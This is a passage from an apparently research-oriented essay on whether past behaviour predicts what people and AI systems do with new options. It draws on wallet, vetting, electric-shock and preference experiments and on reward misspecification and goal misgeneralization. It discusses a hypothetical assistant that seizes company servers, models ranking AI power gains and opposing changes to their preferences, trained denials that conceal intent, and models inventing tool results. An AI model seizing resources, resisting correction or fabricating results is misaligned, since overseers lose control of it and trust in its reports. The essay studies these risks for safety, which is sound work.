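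An older experiment gave the opposite result. Felson and Clarke describe how researchers scattered stamped letters in the street, and people were less likely to post those that contained money. In the leadership game described earlier, leaders were also more likely to hurt their group when they could take a larger sum. So the effect of higher stakes seems to depend on the situation, and perhaps on whether taking the money feels like theft. The largest sum in the wallets was under $100, which is weak evidence of what people would do with a million.

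Even within the range of sums it covered, the wallet experiment can't show whether the same people would be honest with both small and large sums, because each wallet went to a different person. In the three countries, 46 per cent of employees given an empty wallet reported it, as did 72 per cent of those given a full one. These rates are consistent with anywhere from 39 to 100 per cent of the people who would report an empty wallet also reporting a full one. The minimum is 39 per cent because the two groups must overlap by at least 46 + 72 − 100 = 18 per cent of employees, and 18 is 39 per cent of 46.

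A person's failure to return a wallet may also have little to do with honesty. China had the lowest reporting rate in the original experiment, at 7 per cent for wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary people there rarely use email. They left wallets in Shanghai and Beijing with a code for contacting the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and on average, 59.3 per cent of finders reported them. The researchers warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the experiments differed in several ways. Still, it would be a mistake to judge people's honesty by whether they sent an email when they rarely use email.

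If some people are honest only with small sums, a long record of honesty with small sums is limited evidence of how someone would treat large ones. Suppose 90 per cent of cashiers would never steal, 5 per cent would steal any amount, and 5 per cent would leave the till alone but empty the safe. Years of honest work at the till would eventually rule out those who would steal any amount. The chance that a cashier with that record would leave the safe alone would then be 90/95, or about 94.7 per cent, and no further work at the till could raise it.

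### Vetting and staged trust

Organisations usually look beyond a person's work record before giving them dangerous access. Before granting a security clearance, a government may examine someone's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and interview people who know them. These checks can reveal a motive, such as heavy debt, that has never led to a crime. The Peterborough study gives some support for looking beyond a person's record, since questions about morals and self-control helped to predict ordinary youth crime. But candidates for a sensitive job have good reason to give the answers the employer wants, and the teenagers in the study weren't applying for anything.

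It is hard to measure how well vetting predicts betrayal. Employers don't give secrets to the people they reject, so they never learn how many would have been loyal. Some people who pass never have an opportunity to betray their employer that is worth taking, and an uncaught spy looks loyal. Vetting can also miss people who are already spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two polygraph tests during that time.

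Betrayal is also rare, so even a good test mostly flags loyal people. Suppose that 10 of an agency's 10,000 employees would sell secrets, and that a test identifies 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 8 of the 10 and miss two. It would also flag about 500 loyal employees, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flagged would be disloyal.

Another approach is to extend trust in stages. A bank might let a new employee approve payments of up to £500, then £5,000, then £50,000, so that each stage provides openings of a new size while limiting what the bank can lose. In the cashier example, a period with access to a small safe could expose some of those who are honest only at the till. However, each promotion still depends on a guess about the next amount, and someone who is waiting for the largest one has every reason to behave well until then. (Developers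 could give AI systems graded tests on a similar principle.)

Organisations also use guardians, such as a second person who must approve large payments. Guardians protect the money without anyone having to predict who would steal it, but they also make good behaviour less informative. If a bank supervises its cashiers so closely that none of them could steal, it learns nothing about which of them would steal without supervision. If it then promotes its longest-serving cashier to a post where she works alone, it is relying on whatever it believed about her when it hired her. A developer that has blocked every harmful action an AI system might take is in much the same position when it considers removing the blocks.

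## Hypothetical choices and choices with consequences, in people and in language models

A bank that has never let its cashier near the safe could ask her what she would do if she had the key. Her answer would at least be about the safe, unlike her years of honest work at the till. How much the bank should trust her answer depends on how well people's answers to hypothetical questions match what they do when the choice is real. Economists and psychologists have measured this many times, and researchers have recently begun to make similar comparisons for language models.

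### What people say they would pay

A cleaner river has no market price, so economists who want to know its value ask people what they would pay for it. To check whether such answers are reliable, researchers ask people what they would pay for goods that can be sold, then see what the same people or a similar group actually pay. People usually state more than they pay, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias.

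*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) included only studies that measured stated and actual values by the same method. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the mean ratio of stated to actual value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. A few extreme ratios, the highest of which was 25, account for much of the mean. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, found overstatement by a factor of two. The overstatement seems to be much smaller for consumer goods, averaging 21 per cent in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt,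 2020).

Sometimes there is no bias at all. Murphy and colleagues mention a study in which people bought pints of strawberries for about as much as others had said they would pay. But the bias tends to grow with the sum. The simplest equation that Murphy and colleagues fitted to their data, with amounts in dollars, is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated) + 0.046 × (ln(stated))².

If people say they would pay $7.18 on average, the equation predicts that they will actually pay $3.89. If they say $26.55, it predicts $10.24, so the ratio of stated to predicted payment rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask an AI system about the most valuable option it could have.

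The amounts people say they would pay can be too high and still rank goods in the right order. Under this equation, people always pay more for the goods they said they would pay more for. But if someone says they would pay $30 for a concert and a ticket costs $20, the equation predicts that they will actually pay only about $11, so they won't buy the ticket. A supervisor who wants to know whether an assistant would take the company's servers also needs to predict a single decision, and a correct ranking of the assistant's other options is little help with that.

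Researchers disagree about which form of question gives the most accurate answers. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overestimated what people would pay by more than direct questions did, contrary to the usual view in marketing. It would be useful to settle this disagreement because studies of language models rely heavily on choices between two options.

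### Electric shocks, imagined and real

Moral choices can show much larger gaps. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. They could spend up to £1 to weaken each shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. They would keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. After each decision, they watched the volunteer's hand react on what they believed was live video. On average they kept £12.52 of the £20, and everyone kept something.

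Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7 per cent said they would keep any money. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74 per cent expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

However, the two groups may not have had quite the same options. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of the answers are almost exactly what we would get if two of the 26 people had kept the full £20 and the rest had kept nothing. If people did answer that way, those who would really have kept about half had no obvious way to say so, and part of the gap between imagined and real choices may come from the question. In a second experiment, people's imagined choices moved closer to the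 real ones as the researchers gave them more detail about the situation.

In another experiment, more people were willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages connected to an electroshock machine. In 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock. Students who only imagined this were twice as likely not to press the button as the 192 who faced the choice.

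The students in the laboratory had also judged ten written dilemmas a week or two earlier, and their judgments did not predict whether they pressed the button. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, points out that similar judgments did predict what the other group said about the imagined mice. Bostyn and Roets calculate that their experiment had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting an equally strong link with real behaviour. Answers to hypothetical questions can therefore agree with one another and still predict poorly what people do.

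Hypothetical answers have predicted real choices better in other experiments. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead, and their answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. Colman (2019), in a comment on the mouse study, cites earlier comparisons of imagined and real dilemmas, including one about meals for orphans in which the difference went the opposite way from the mouse study. There is no standard correction for predicting a real moral choice from an imagined one.

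The best-known gap between hypothetical and real choices comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that about 1 per cent of people would continue to the maximum of 450 volts. In the first experiment he published, 26 of 40 men did. He later asked 110 other people how far they would go themselves, and none expected to reach the maximum. Some volunteers may have suspected that the shocks were fake, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1 and 65 per cent.

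One explanation for these gaps is that people imagine a choice calmly but make it while frightened, tempted or under pressure, and don't foresee how much this will affect them. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of similar dilemmas, calls this the "hot/cold empathy gap". A language model may have no equivalent of fear, but it could still respond differently to a one-line question than to a long, detailed task, as people did in the second experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues.

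### Asking language models to rank outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what language models prefer by asking them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, ten times in each order, because models may favour whichever option comes first.

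The researchers then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has 0.2, and their variances add up to 1, the model should pick x 79 per cent of the time, since Φ(0.8) is about 0.79. Fitting the function took 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers tested it on pairs they had held back.

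The fitted utilities predicted which outcome OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred in 92 per cent of these pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a program that answered at random. The largest models had cycles of contradictory preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. More capable models were generally more consistent. Their rankings also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors to them or put them in the middle of a long programming task.

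The researchers also trained simple formulas, called probes, on three models of different sizes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads the description). With the smallest model, the probes did little better than chance. With the largest, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the model's answers. The large model therefore computes something closely related to its ranking when it reads about an outcome. This might be the model's own ranking or an estimate of how good most people would consider the outcome. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to decide what to do.

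Researchers can apply this method to outcomes that no model has ever been able to bring about. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then measured how closely the scores matched the models' utilities. More capable models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force, although a few ranked these outcomes fairly high. Other kinds of power had a moderate positive correlation with utility, and this correlation did not rise or fall with capability. The models also gave moderately high rankings to outcomes in which AIs like themselves spread. In another test, more capable models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers say this does not mean current models actively resist such changes.

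From GPT-4o's choices between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If someone asks it directly, however, the same model may deny that it values one country's people more than another's. Mazeika and colleagues think the comparisons show what the model really values, and that values like these have already emerged in AI systems. But the comparisons and the denial are both answers to hypothetical questions, and the comparisons need not be a better guide to behaviour because they are more consistent. A model that had learned to answer as a particular character would also have a consistent ranking.

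### Letting models decline to choose

A model that is allowed to answer only "A" or "B" has to express a preference even if it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much this matters with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model directly which of two values was more important, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They also gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which the possible actions served different values, and ranked the values again by the models' choices. They call the preferences in the second ranking "revealed", but the models only said what they would do, so in the terms used here both rankings show stated preferences.

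When the models had to choose every time, agreement between the two rankings varied widely among models. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions, and left these answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose considerably. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the direct questions. Many of their earlier answers seem to have reflected weak preferences or none, and to have obscured the firmer ones.

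When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, so their second ranking depended on the few remaining choices. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that a system's preferences may be incomplete, and doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves. A forced answer to "would you take the servers?" could similarly suggest a settled preference where there is none.

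Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values in its standing instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This often made the two rankings agree less.

### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten providers. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to start work on that task, so its preferences were revealed, not just stated.

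To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of chess ratings. If task i has score E_i and task j has score E_j, the probability that the model picks i is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_i − E_j + α)/400)),

where i comes first in the prompt and α is the model's bias towards the first position. A task that is 600 points ahead wins 97 per cent of the time if there is no position bias. The correction for α matters, because some models were extremely biased. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two equally attractive work tasks, the odds that it would pick the first were 257 to 1.

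In the first experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals), and three were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance in so small a group.

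Wang and colleagues find this surprising, because developers want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it. But a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might also appear to avoid tedium. Sorting 160 words gives it more chances to make a definite mistake than sorting 80, whereas no metaphor is definitely wrong.

The second experiment used questions from Quora in nine categories, such as factual lookup and relationship advice. The researchers added a tenth category, called "leisure", by asking models to write about anything they wanted and then using another model to invent questions that would produce similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the others, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts came next, while ethical judgments and product recommendations were unpopular with all 20 models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest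 answer would be unwelcome, even when it might have helped.

Calling this category "leisure" implies that models enjoy it, which has not been established. When models could write freely, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and silence. They may choose questions about such subjects because they like them, or because they produce this kind of text most readily when given no other direction. The difference may not matter much for predicting behaviour, since in either case they will tend to choose such questions when they can.

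In the third experiment, the models chose between realistic work assignments from nine sectors of the economy. They favoured professional and technical work and avoided real estate, though their choices varied more from model to model than they had for the questions.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made more consistent choices. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But position bias can create cycles. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened only slightly for the questions, to −0.60, but to −0.25 for the work assignments, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all the models because a cycle is inconsistent whatever causes it. That is a reasonable way to describe behaviour, but it leaves open whether more capable models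 have better-defined preferences or are just less affected by the order of the options.

These results probably come closest so far to revealing latent preferences in language models. People normally give an assistant a task without offering an alternative, so its work gives little sign that it would rather write metaphors than sort words. The models did not hide this preference, which appeared as soon as somebody offered them the choice. Developers also had no obvious reason to expect it, although Wang and colleagues could not test models before post-training to find out where it came from.

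The models had written similar essays, but they did different things when the researchers also gave them some free time with a command line and web access. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The activities were harmless, and each session lasted at most ten turns. Someone who had read only the essays would have had little idea how differently the models would behave once they had more options.

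### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

People who want something will usually make an effort to get it. Collector, for example, would presumably have done better work for more computing time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They first measured seven models' preferences using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes compared were policies and numbers of lives saved, for people of different countries and religions and for different animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

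Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the judges should have favoured the entries written for highly ranked outcomes.

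They chose those entries 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The researchers ran several other comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | How often the judges chose the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
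| Request for the best possible effort, against no request | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

A direct request improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't improve it, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

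The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay for the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that the models did worse work when the same kind of competition offered a harmful outcome. That shows the models took account of the outcome, but not that they expected anyone to pay for it. Developers train models to avoid harmful subjects, so a model could write less well after reading about one whether or not it believed the offer.

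Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour, and that seemingly bad preferences found in this way are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is a serious problem for the claim that such rankings are goals. GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives is less alarming if such rankings don't affect how well a model works. But preferences might affect things other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A preference could also influence which task a model picks without affecting how hard it works on it, just as an employee might prefer one project but work equally hard on another.

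The safety argument most needs evidence about outcomes that would give the model something it could use, but none of the experiment's outcomes would have done so. A model like Collector might write a better essay to get more computing time but not to save pandas. The same design could easily test this by promising the winner extra computing time or freedom from supervision.

### What an answer about seizing resources is worth

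In all these studies, the researchers offered the models both options, so no choice broke a rule. A model that picks the shorter list when it has a choice may still sort the longer one when someone tells it to. Its preference between two permitted tasks doesn't show whether it would do something forbidden to get the one it prefers. The stakes were also small. The choices show how much weight models give to tedium, subject matter and an unwelcome truth, but no model had to choose between succeeding at a task and gaining power.

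A developer can ask a model about power directly, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but training may have shaped the answer. Developers reward models for sensible, reassuring responses such as "I would not take the servers". Collector could learn to say this without intending to deceive, and still take the servers once it had the chance. Suppose that after training, 99 per cent of assistants like Worker and 95 per cent of assistants like Collector say they would leave the servers alone. That answer favours Worker by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04:1. The opposite answer favours Collector by 0.05/0.01, or 5:1. An admission is therefore much more informative than a denial, though less so if models sometimes give alarming answers because their training data contains many stories about dangerous machines.

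Developers could test how reliable a model's answers are by asking what it would do in situations they can safely create, then creating them. If it answers that it would finish a long list but then picks the short one, they know to discount its answers about lists. Economists do something similar when they use real purchases to correct survey answers. But a correction that works for a few dollars may be far too small for a few hundred, and nobody can offer a model control of a company's real servers to check its answer. Developers can instead make the question more realistic, as FeldmanHall and colleagues did for the electric shocks, by giving the model a detailed task in which it seems able to take the servers and seeing what it does.

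## How trained policies behave when new actions are added

Testing what an AI system would do with a new action works only if the system can choose that action. In the invented example, Collector took the servers as soon as the company connected them. Many real systems could not have done so because of how their policies map situations to actions.

### Five kinds of policy

The simplest kind of policy has a fixed list of outputs. A neural network gives each action on the list a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the list has three actions: doing a task well, doing it badly and doing nothing. If a company connects this policy to its servers, the probability that the policy takes them is zero, because no output stands for that action.

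Engineers could add a fourth output, but its score would be arbitrary until they trained it. Suppose the old outputs have scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If the new output's random starting weights give it a score of 0, the policy takes the servers 1.7 per cent of the time. If they give it a score of 3, the figure is 26 per cent. Both figures would be the same if the new output printed a page instead, so neither is evidence of a preference for servers.

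A third kind of policy scores each available action from a description given as input. It can score a new action immediately, using whatever it learned from the old ones.

A planner has a model that predicts what each action will lead to and an estimate of each outcome's reward. It searches possible plans and carries out the one with the highest estimated reward. If its model can predict what a new action does, the planner will choose that action without any practice whenever a plan that includes it has the highest estimate. Worker and Collector are simple planners. Developers could add the servers to a planner's model without connecting the real ones, then see which plan it picks.

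A language model needs no new output to use a new tool, because it uses the tool by writing text. The developer only has to describe the tool in the prompt and set up software to act on what the model writes.

### How a learned value reaches an unseen action

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem of using new actions without further training, which they call zero-shot generalisation. Their policy represents each action by a list of numbers that summarises what the action does. Through reinforcement learning, the policy learns a function that scores each available action from its representation and the current situation. The policy then turns the scores into probabilities, as the logit model of Bay Area commuters does.

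Suppose an assistant represents each program it can run by two numbers, the work the program finishes and the computing capacity it uses. In training, programs that used more capacity tended to finish sooner and earn more reward, so the assistant learned to score a program as work + 0.5 × capacity. It then gains the option of taking all the company's servers.

| Action | Work | Capacity | Score | Chance before | Chance after |
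|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Standard program | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 34.8% | 1.1% |
| Fast program | 2 | 2 | 3 | 57.4% | 1.8% |
| Take the servers | 2 | 10 | 7 | not available | 96.9% |

The assistant takes the servers at almost every opportunity, although nobody ever rewarded it for doing so. Taking them finishes no more work than running the fast program, but the assistant has learned to value capacity as well as finished work.

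Now suppose that no program in training used extra capacity. The weight on capacity would then have had no effect on the assistant's choices, so training would have left it at its random starting value. If that value was 0.3, the servers score 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, and the assistant takes them 89 per cent of the time. If it was −0.3, they score −1, and the assistant takes them 2 per cent of the time. Two assistants could therefore behave identically throughout training and still have opposite latent preferences about the servers because of their random starting values.

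In a real policy, f is usually a neural network rather than a weighted sum, so its scores for unusual actions are harder to predict.

### Simple agents with unfamiliar tools

Jain and colleagues tested their method in four artificial environments. In the most elaborate, a physics puzzle called CREATE, an agent has to guide a ball to a goal by placing tools such as ramps, cannons and fans in its path. For each of the 2,111 tools, the researchers recorded 1,024 paths of a test ball launched at it from different directions and at different speeds, and a neural network condensed these paths into a representation of the tool. They trained the agent with about half the tools, then tested it on others it had never used.

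The method did better with unseen actions than all three alternatives tested, on three CREATE tasks and in the other three environments. One alternative was a policy with a fixed list of outputs. When it picked a familiar tool, the researchers substituted the most similar new one. This did well in training but poorly with new tools, because the most similar-looking tool may not be the most useful.

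On one task, a fixed-output policy with a new final layer needed over a million steps of further training to match what the new method achieved without any. Training from scratch took about three million steps.

The agent also had some success with classes of tools it had not trained with, such as conveyor belts and fans, though less than with new versions of familiar tools. In general, its performance fell gradually as the tools differed more from those in its training. It sometimes misjudged the direction of a conveyor belt. In another environment, where it had to build a tall tower, it sometimes started with a pyramid, which is tall but hard to build on.

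Recording a thousand examples of each action is often impractical. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) developed AGLO, a method that needs fewer than ten. They compared it with Jain and colleagues' method and with a simpler version that summarises each observation separately. The table shows how often each agent got the ball to the goal using unseen tools, with nine observations of each tool.

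| Task | Simpler version | Jain and colleagues' method | AGLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 6% | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 1% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0% | 8% |

AGLO also trains its policy on invented actions, made by blending the representations of two real ones. This wider range of training actions helped the agent use new ones. In a version of the Push task with five observations per tool, its success rate fell from 23 to 7 per cent when it trained without the invented actions.

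More recent agents can adapt to a new set of actions without any change to their weights, by using a record of what has happened so far. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, reports that such agents can handle action sets that differ in size, order and meaning. Adapting is harder if the actions change partway through, because the record still contains actions from the old set. An AI assistant that gains a tool in the middle of a long job could have a similar difficulty.

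These results show that a trained policy can use a new action immediately. However, every tool in CREATE was a way to move the ball, which is what the researchers wanted the agent to do, so none of them could have revealed an unwanted goal.

### Early examples of unwanted behaviour

Agents in an OpenAI experiment showed unwanted behaviour, though they never gained a new action. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight, and seekers earned a point when they could see a hider.

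After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to get in using ramps, and after another 10 million the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the shelter, though the researchers had expected no further progress. Surfing worked because a quirk in the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking up all the boxes before they built anything.

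Box surfing had been possible from the first game, but seekers didn't surf in the first 300 million games because they had not discovered how, not because they were unwilling. In the terms used here, they gained the option through capability. But the experiment doesn't reveal a hidden goal, since the seekers earned points for seeing hiders throughout and surfing was another way to see them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied more directly how unwanted behaviour depends on what an agent can do. They trained agents on nine flawed reward functions and compared the results with what the designers wanted. In one simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journey times, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars.

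Small networks learned to merge with only a slight effect on the traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which can raise the average speed they were rewarded for. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all ten slow to 60 kilometres an hour, the average is 60. If it stays stopped and the other nine do 80, the average is 72, even though the waiting car never arrives.

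As the networks grew, the measured reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply, with little warning in the earlier trend. Pan and colleagues found this abrupt shift for four of the nine measures. For another, the true reward fell without a sudden change in behaviour, and the remaining four caused no such problem. They also tried to identify the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detection methods in their main comparison performed about as well as guessing on at least one task.

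Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the agent could control a car's acceleration. With finer control, the measured reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. This is close to the worry about new actions, but they trained a separate agent at each level of control, so the result doesn't show what an agent trained with coarse control would do if it were given finer control afterwards.

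### The coin at the end of the level

Pan and colleagues' agents misbehaved because their reward was wrong, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

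Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of this kind, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent missed the coin because it went to the wrong place, though it dodged the obstacles as well as ever. An agent that missed the coin because it fell into the first pit would have failed through lack of skill instead.

Counting how often an agent gets the coin can hide the problem, because the coin is often on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it could be anywhere, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

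A small change to training can largely prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. These results support the earlier point that training settles a preference only if it includes cases where the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

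Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to the Collector example. An agent moved through a maze collecting keys and earned a reward each time it used one to open a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. It had learned to pursue a resource for its own sake because the resource had always been useful in training.

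In both games, the change put the agent in a new situation but left it with the same buttons. A new action gives a policy something else to choose, whereas a new situation changes what the policy sees or what its existing choices lead to. Either can create a new option by making a new outcome possible.

In one version of CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the previously solid wall at the end of the level. While the wall was solid, an agent that wanted to reach it and one that wanted to go as far right as possible would have behaved identically. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Making the wall passable gave the agent a new option without adding to its controls, and its choice distinguished between the two goals.

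### Language models with new tools

For a language model, a new tool is also a new situation in this sense. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up in which the prompt lists each tool's name, function and required inputs. The model writes a request in a set format, and a separate program detects it, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Connecting a model to a company's servers would change what happens when it writes certain words, and the prompt would describe this change, but the model could already write those words.

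The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains that to use an unseen tool, a model has to understand the tool's documentation rather than rely on memorised patterns. To test how well models do this, Lv and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One version learned by imitating worked examples, and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. They then changed one tool at a time. The table gives each version's accuracy, averaged over the same three tools.

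| Change | Trained on examples | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Tool has a random name, such as "Tool_c3d8" | 65% | 86% |
| Old tool's description forbids its usual use, and a new tool does the job | 50% | 69% |
| Old tool returns a message naming its replacement | 57% | 89% |

The version trained by reinforcement lost much less accuracy when a tool had a meaningless name, so it must have relied more on the tool's description. The version trained on examples was more like the assistant with only habits. It often called a familiar tool even when the tool's description said not to, and sometimes carried on as if a failed call had worked.

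In another test, the researchers added a single tool that could replace a whole chain of steps. As soon as the version trained with reinforcement learning read about the tool, it abandoned the routine it had practised and used the tool instead. This is probably the closest of these results to the worry about new options, though here the shortcut was exactly what a user would want.

Both versions behaved worse when an option was taken away. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, they usually made up an answer. The version trained by reinforcement often noted that the tool wasn't working but still invented a result. Lv and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its rewards always to produce an answer, because every problem in training had one. When the researchers added examples of giving up appropriately to the other version's training, along with other disruptions,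 its rate of correct refusals on one such test rose from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent.

Models can also overlook new tools and keep using familiar ones. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, illustrate this with a model that needs a joke-of-the-day tool but keeps using a search engine, which it has seen far more often. They trained models to try out unfamiliar tools before starting a task. This raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 69 to 86 per cent on one set of tasks unlike those in training, and from 17 to 37 per cent on another. A different training method also improved its results on the second set, but lowered its success rate on the first to 56 per cent.

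Developers have good reasons to train models this way, but it makes a model's past behavior less useful for predicting what it will do with a new tool. A model that experiments with every tool it receives will discover unintended uses sooner than one that sticks to what it knows. Both studies trained small models, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of leading systems.

### Which designs the worry applies to

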